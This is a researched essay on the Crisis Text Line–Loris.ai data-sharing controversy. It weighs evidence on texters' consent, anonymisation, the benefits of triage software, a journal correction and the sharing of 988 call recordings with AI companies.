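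Zeavin is also partly wrong about Loris's clients. Vice found testimonials on Loris's website from Lyft and from Freshly, a meal delivery company, but its article does not name Uber as a client. The article quotes Lublin's comparison of the hotline to "Uber or Lyft for volunteerism", which may be how Uber got into Zeavin's summary. "Bots" is at best a loose description, since the nonprofit describes software for coaching human agents.

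### The police in the background

Zeavin thought the coverage had neglected a more dangerous use of hotline data. The scandal "isn't just about selling the data", she said, because services also use what they know about callers to send the police to them, as Crisis Text Line did. She and Calou had persuaded Slate's editors to end their 2022 article with five other places to seek help, so that it would not direct readers only to the services it criticised.

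Mad in America made a similar complaint in May 2022, writing that major news media other than Slate had largely ignored call tracing. Zeavin wrote the Slate article, so the exception supports her point. But reporters did cover call tracing separately from Loris. The Markup reported on the proposal to track 988 calls automatically. Zeavin overstated the result of that proposal when she said in 2023 that 988 locates callers "down to their address level". 988 centres had to ask 911 to trace a call, and did so for a small minority of callers.

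Her underlying point holds despite the error. Crisis Text Line answered its critics by saying that it had removed names before Loris saw the messages. Removing names does not protect a texter from an unwanted police visit, because the service still has the texter's contact details and can pass them to emergency responders. Anonymity that prevents such visits mattered most to the callers Mayes had in mind, who feared the police and forced treatment.

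## Crisis Text Line's defence, and the evidence on consent, anonymity and benefit

The best case for Crisis Text Line rests on its duty to the next person who texts. When the queue is long, software trained on earlier conversations can move someone who plans to die tonight ahead of someone who is worried about exams. *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, which Crisis Text Line posted after Politico's report, credited this ranking to data from over 200 million messages. The organisation had also learned from the same data that teenagers needed more help at night.

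danah boyd, who oversaw research for the board, applied the same reasoning to outside academics. Crisis Text Line could not afford to analyse everything it held, and other services could use what researchers found. boyd had mostly opposed research on the traces people leave on private companies' systems, and made an exception because the findings could come back to texters as better-trained volunteers.

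Money was also part of the defence. Funders kept urging the charity to find other income, and large technology companies sent it their users in crisis but often paid nothing, because they "believed that traffic was a good enough gift". Loris offered a way to earn income without selling the data outright. The organisation wrote that Loris would also make customer support "more human and empathetic" and would see only records with the personal details removed.

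Someone can accept the ranking and the research and still reject Loris, and boyd ended up close to that position, writing of the vote to create the company, "Knowing what I know now, I would not have." boyd also conceded that the organisation had explained too little about its use of data, and that as chair boyd had deliberately left the Loris contract alone while dealing with staff complaints.

The board had received a warning before Politico's report. In his petition *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021), the volunteer Tim Reierson called for an end to the commercial use of data and for a code of ethics written first by people who had been in crisis, volunteers and staff. By his account, boyd emailed him on 23 August 2021, five months before the report, to say that the board had already considered the issue and that his actions could cause harm.

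### Consent

"A ToS [terms of service] is not consent," boyd wrote. boyd had assumed from the start that nobody would read the terms, and told colleagues to plan accordingly. Yet the organisation still relies on them. In 2025 its chief executive, Dena Trujillo, wrote that texters "must consent to the policy to use the service". An agreement carries moral weight when people understand it and can refuse without losing something they badly need. A person who is thinking about suicide and receives a link to 50 paragraphs is unlikely to understand them, or to be able to refuse without losing needed help.

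Even a careful reader of Crisis Text Line's terms might not have expected it to share data with Loris. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) quotes terms that described sharing data with researchers at universities and other institutions, typically for insights that would improve the service for texters. Reierson points out that the same terms gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. That clause might have legally permitted sharing data with Loris, but a teenager would reasonably have expected academic research.

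Crisis Text Line had also promised on its website in 2016 that it would never allow commercial use of its data. By January 2018, when Loris received its licence, the line had held more than 1.7 million conversations with about 846,000 people, many of them while the promise was in place. It is unclear whether Loris received conversations from that period. The promise was on a page for researchers, so few texters would have seen it, and it probably influenced few decisions to text. It is more damaging as evidence of what the organisation thought, because Crisis Text Line had called commercial use "gross" before it had a company to offer the data to.

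Zeavin estimates that about half of the texters were under 18. Reierson notes that the rules for research on children are stricter, and that the 2019 paper hardly discusses them. Those rules might have made little difference. Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authors' Reply*, their response to him, that American ethics boards often treat a study of records without identifying details as outside the rules on human subjects. This exemption assumes that removing those details prevents people from being identified.

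Volunteers also wrote part of every conversation, and Trujillo says they all accepted policies disclosing that researchers might receive anonymised data. Reierson, who volunteered from April 2020 to August 2021, asked the legal department in 2022 whether it believed volunteers had consented to research, and got no answer. He dates the first policy written specifically for volunteers to October 2022, while Trujillo dates it to 2021. Both could be right, since the October version carries a "last updated" date and an earlier version may exist. Trujillo defends only the use of the data for research, and does not claim that volunteers agreed to let a company build products from their words.

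According to its *Data Philosophy*, Crisis Text Line invites feedback at the end of every conversation. It would have been better to ask then whether it could use the exchange for something other than crisis help. Most people would probably have ignored the question, leaving Loris with a smaller and less representative dataset. The blunter warning that Keith Porcaro imagined in WIRED could frighten off someone in danger, but that risk is a reason to give up the commercial use rather than keep quiet about it.

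Zeavin's argument depends on consent more than on any other disputed point. Patients can let a clinician share what they said. If texters had knowingly let Crisis Text Line share their conversations with Loris, Zeavin's charge that the line broke a duty of care would be much weaker.

### Anonymity

Crisis Text Line's software deletes names, addresses, city names, zip codes, email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, and the organisation says it errs on the side of deleting too much. But the stories people tell in a crisis can still identify them. A girl might write that her father coaches the school swimming team and that her brother died in a crash on the night of the prom. None of these details is on the list, but many people in her town would know who she was.

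Suppose a conversation contains three unrelated facts, each true of one American in a thousand. About one person in a billion would fit all three by chance, and the country has 340 million people, so the texter is probably the only match. Pisani and colleagues warned in 2019 that it takes "remarkably few pieces of information" to single someone out, and that combining two datasets makes this easier.

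The research programme therefore used other safeguards besides scrubbing. Each team received only the variables it needed, for up to a year, on a virtual computer that blocked copying and exporting. Staff blurred risky details, such as the name of a university, and checked results before publication. Researchers needed approval from their university's ethics board, and the university also had to sign the agreement.

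boyd wrote that the agreement with Loris "paralleled" this one. It cannot have matched it fully, because the research rules excluded projects that targeted for-profit ventures or planned to make money from their results. Crisis Text Line also maintained that it shared scrubbed data only in "secure environments that we control", which fits poorly with its later request that Loris delete the data.

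The risk was real, but neither Reierson nor EPIC, the privacy watchdog, points to a texter whom anyone identified. People may have lost more privacy before they reached a counsellor. The Markup's *Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity* (2023) found that the websites of dozens of crisis lines sent data about their visitors to Facebook. Clicking a button to call for help often sent Facebook a signal, and some sites also passed on names or ID numbers.

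EPIC condemned commercial use of the data, no matter how well it was scrubbed, because the arrangement made money from people's most vulnerable moments. It did not object to academic research on scrubbed data.

This is also why EPIC objected when Crisis Text Line, in its defence, cited EPIC's old praise as proof that an independent watchdog had "substantiated" its scrubbing. EPIC had never carried out a technical review. The praise came from a 2018 letter supporting Crisis Text Line's request that the FCC classify it as a "public safety service", which could obtain phone location data in emergencies. From Zeavin's point of view, the letter itself is also troubling, because location data lets a service send the police.

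Her objection to Loris, like EPIC's, would survive perfect scrubbing. It does not require that anyone could have recognised a texter.

### Benefit

Crisis Text Line described its ranking software as "86% effective at identifying texters at imminent risk". This probably means the software catches 86 of every 100 such people, but the figure doesn't include how many others it flags by mistake. Suppose 1,000 people text and 20 are in imminent danger. The software would catch about 17. If it also flagged 5% of the other 980, the front of the queue would hold 66 people, and each of the 17 would wait behind at most 65 others instead of several hundred. The three it missed would wait longer than they would have in order of arrival.

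A harder problem is how the organisation decides who was really at risk. boyd admits that emergency responders do not necessarily report whether a texter survived the night. The 86% may therefore measure agreement with a volunteer's or supervisor's later judgement rather than lives saved. Faster answers for people who say they have taken pills are still very likely to help. Of Zeavin's criticisms, her dismissal of the software as "matching" is the most vulnerable to this evidence, but her case against Loris doesn't depend on that criticism.

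When Pisani and colleagues wrote their paper, none of the research teams had published its analyses. The pilot had cost about $900,000, or about $45,000 for each of the 20 projects accepted from over 100 applications. Many of the academics had no funding for the work and did it at weekends. Crisis Text Line judged the open programme too expensive and replaced it with a few trusted partners and resident fellows.

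Trujillo lists studies that followed, on the use of crisis services after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the mental health effects of Hurricane Ida, and essential workers and their children during the pandemic. Findings like these can help a service plan its staffing. But she cites no study showing that texters got better help as a result, though boyd had allowed the research for that purpose.

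Loris contributed the least. Trujillo stated in January 2025, before Loris was sold, that the charity had never gained financially. She also writes that Crisis Text Line "severed all ties" with the company in 2022. If that included giving up its shares, the charity gained nothing from the sale either.

Crisis Text Line has also produced no evidence that Loris spread empathy. According to boyd, the board allowed access "solely to build models for training that would improve mental health more broadly". Coaching agents through calls from angry customers may make the day less unpleasant for both sides, but that is far less than the reduced need for a crisis line that boyd had hoped for.

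Crisis Text Line separated the uses that help texters from the commercial ones in 2022, when it dropped Loris and kept its ranking, training and research. The boundary is a little blurred, since Reierson found that one paper from the research programme suggested customer service as a possible application. Any company can read a published paper, but it gets only the findings, not the messages. A rule against handing over the messages is easy to write, and the organisation had one in 2016.

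Zeavin's argument depends on Crisis Text Line being able to end the commercial use without ending the ranking. Otherwise, she would have had to weigh texters' privacy against the lives of people waiting in the queue.

### The exchange in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*

Crisis Text Line's other outside endorsement was the 2019 paper, which it presented as the verdict of "leading academics". The organisation's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, and chief medical officer, Shairi Turner, were among the paper's 13 authors. The evaluation that found the pilot satisfactory was internal, and the paper covered only noncommercial data sharing.

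Reierson published an open letter about the paper in November 2021, and the journal ran a shorter version as a commentary in December 2024. Besides consent, he objected that the authors had not declared their ties to Crisis Text Line or mentioned Loris, a company it had created, which had been operating for months when they submitted the paper. They omitted Loris even though they had discussed setting up a separate company to share data with researchers, and reported that Crisis Text Line had decided against it.

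The journal partly agreed, and in a *Correction* (2024) it added the authors' staff and advisory roles, which its policy had required them to declare. Filbin and Turner conceded that they had known about the Loris licence when the paper was submitted. The other authors had not known, and none of the 13 reported a financial stake. The editors found no attempt to deceive and did not retract the paper.

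Trujillo replied in January 2025. She correctly pointed out that Loris did not exist during the pilot, but the gap was short. The research programme closed on 30 September 2017, and Loris was formed on 16 November. She did not address the 2016 promise, and she explained the break with Loris by writing that "the world of technology and data ethics evolved rapidly". That explanation is weak, because the organisation's rule had forbidden commercial use two years before the licence.

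Two further replies came out the same day. Pisani and colleagues accepted that the terms of service could have been simpler, stood by their guidelines for research, and declined to discuss commercial use. They also wrote that nobody on the data advisory board "even knew about Loris.ai". This is hard to reconcile with the *Correction*, since Filbin chaired the Data Ethics Committee, knew about the licence and co-signed the reply. Perhaps they meant only the outside members.

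The other paper, *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, is by the journal's editor, Eysenbach (2025). He agreed that a link to terms does not necessarily amount to informed consent, but defended the research because university ethics boards had to approve it. He thought the "cardinal mistake" was perhaps to promise that companies would never get the data and then change course. He also praised the Data Ethics Committee as a model of independence, which seems generous given that a company executive chaired it. Its outside members may well have been excellent, but nobody showed them the licence, so they could not object to it.

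### Conversations with 988

The dispute moved to a much larger service in June 2024, when the journalist Rob Wipond reported that researchers, AI developers and corporations were receiving recordings of 988 conversations without callers' consent. 988 is a network of more than 200 local centres that had received over 25 million contacts by May 2026, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that funds it.

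One such project on the public record is *Voice-Based AI to Scale Evaluation of Crisis Counseling in 988 Rollout*, a trial that the company Lyssn ran from April 2024 to October 2025 at ProtoCall, a firm that answers 988 calls in New Mexico. It enrolled 81 participants, probably counsellors rather than callers.

Lyssn is a harder case than Loris. Supervisors cannot listen to every call, and Lyssn's software for evaluating counsellors might improve future calls, but it is also a commercial product. Loris could be condemned simply because it did not help callers. Lyssn might help them, so more depends on what they agreed to. According to 988 Lifeline's *What does confidential mean*, the 988 greeting warns callers that the line may record calls for quality assurance. Most people would take that to mean that a supervisor might listen, not an AI company. Callers do not get the same access. Mad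 in America describes a woman who asked for the recording of her call after it led to her detention in a psychiatric hospital. Vibrant, which runs the line, told her to get a court order.

The network's current confidentiality statement, which 988 Lifeline updated in August 2026, limits the sharing of callers' information to listed purposes, such as evaluating the service, investigating deaths and coordinating care. Sharing for any other purpose requires informed consent, a legal duty or an imminent risk of harm. In some states the listed purposes include billing insurers, which Crisis Text Line's board had refused to do. The "de-identified" records that 988 shares with officials still include zip codes, which Crisis Text Line's software deletes.

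The statement also tells callers plainly that "confidential" does not mean "anonymous". Zeavin's wider argument depends on the exception for imminent risk, which lets a centre give the police a caller's details. Mad in America reported that in a 2022 survey of 3.5 million contacts with crisis centres, about half of them 988 centres, police went out in 3.6% of cases.

The rules on AI are less clear. Customer service software is not among the listed purposes, so an arrangement like the one with Loris would seem to need each caller's informed consent. But the statement allows the use of recordings and transcripts "to improve 988 Lifeline service", which could easily cover a company like Lyssn. Each centre also has its own privacy policy. Callers who know they have the option may ask a counsellor not to share their personal information.
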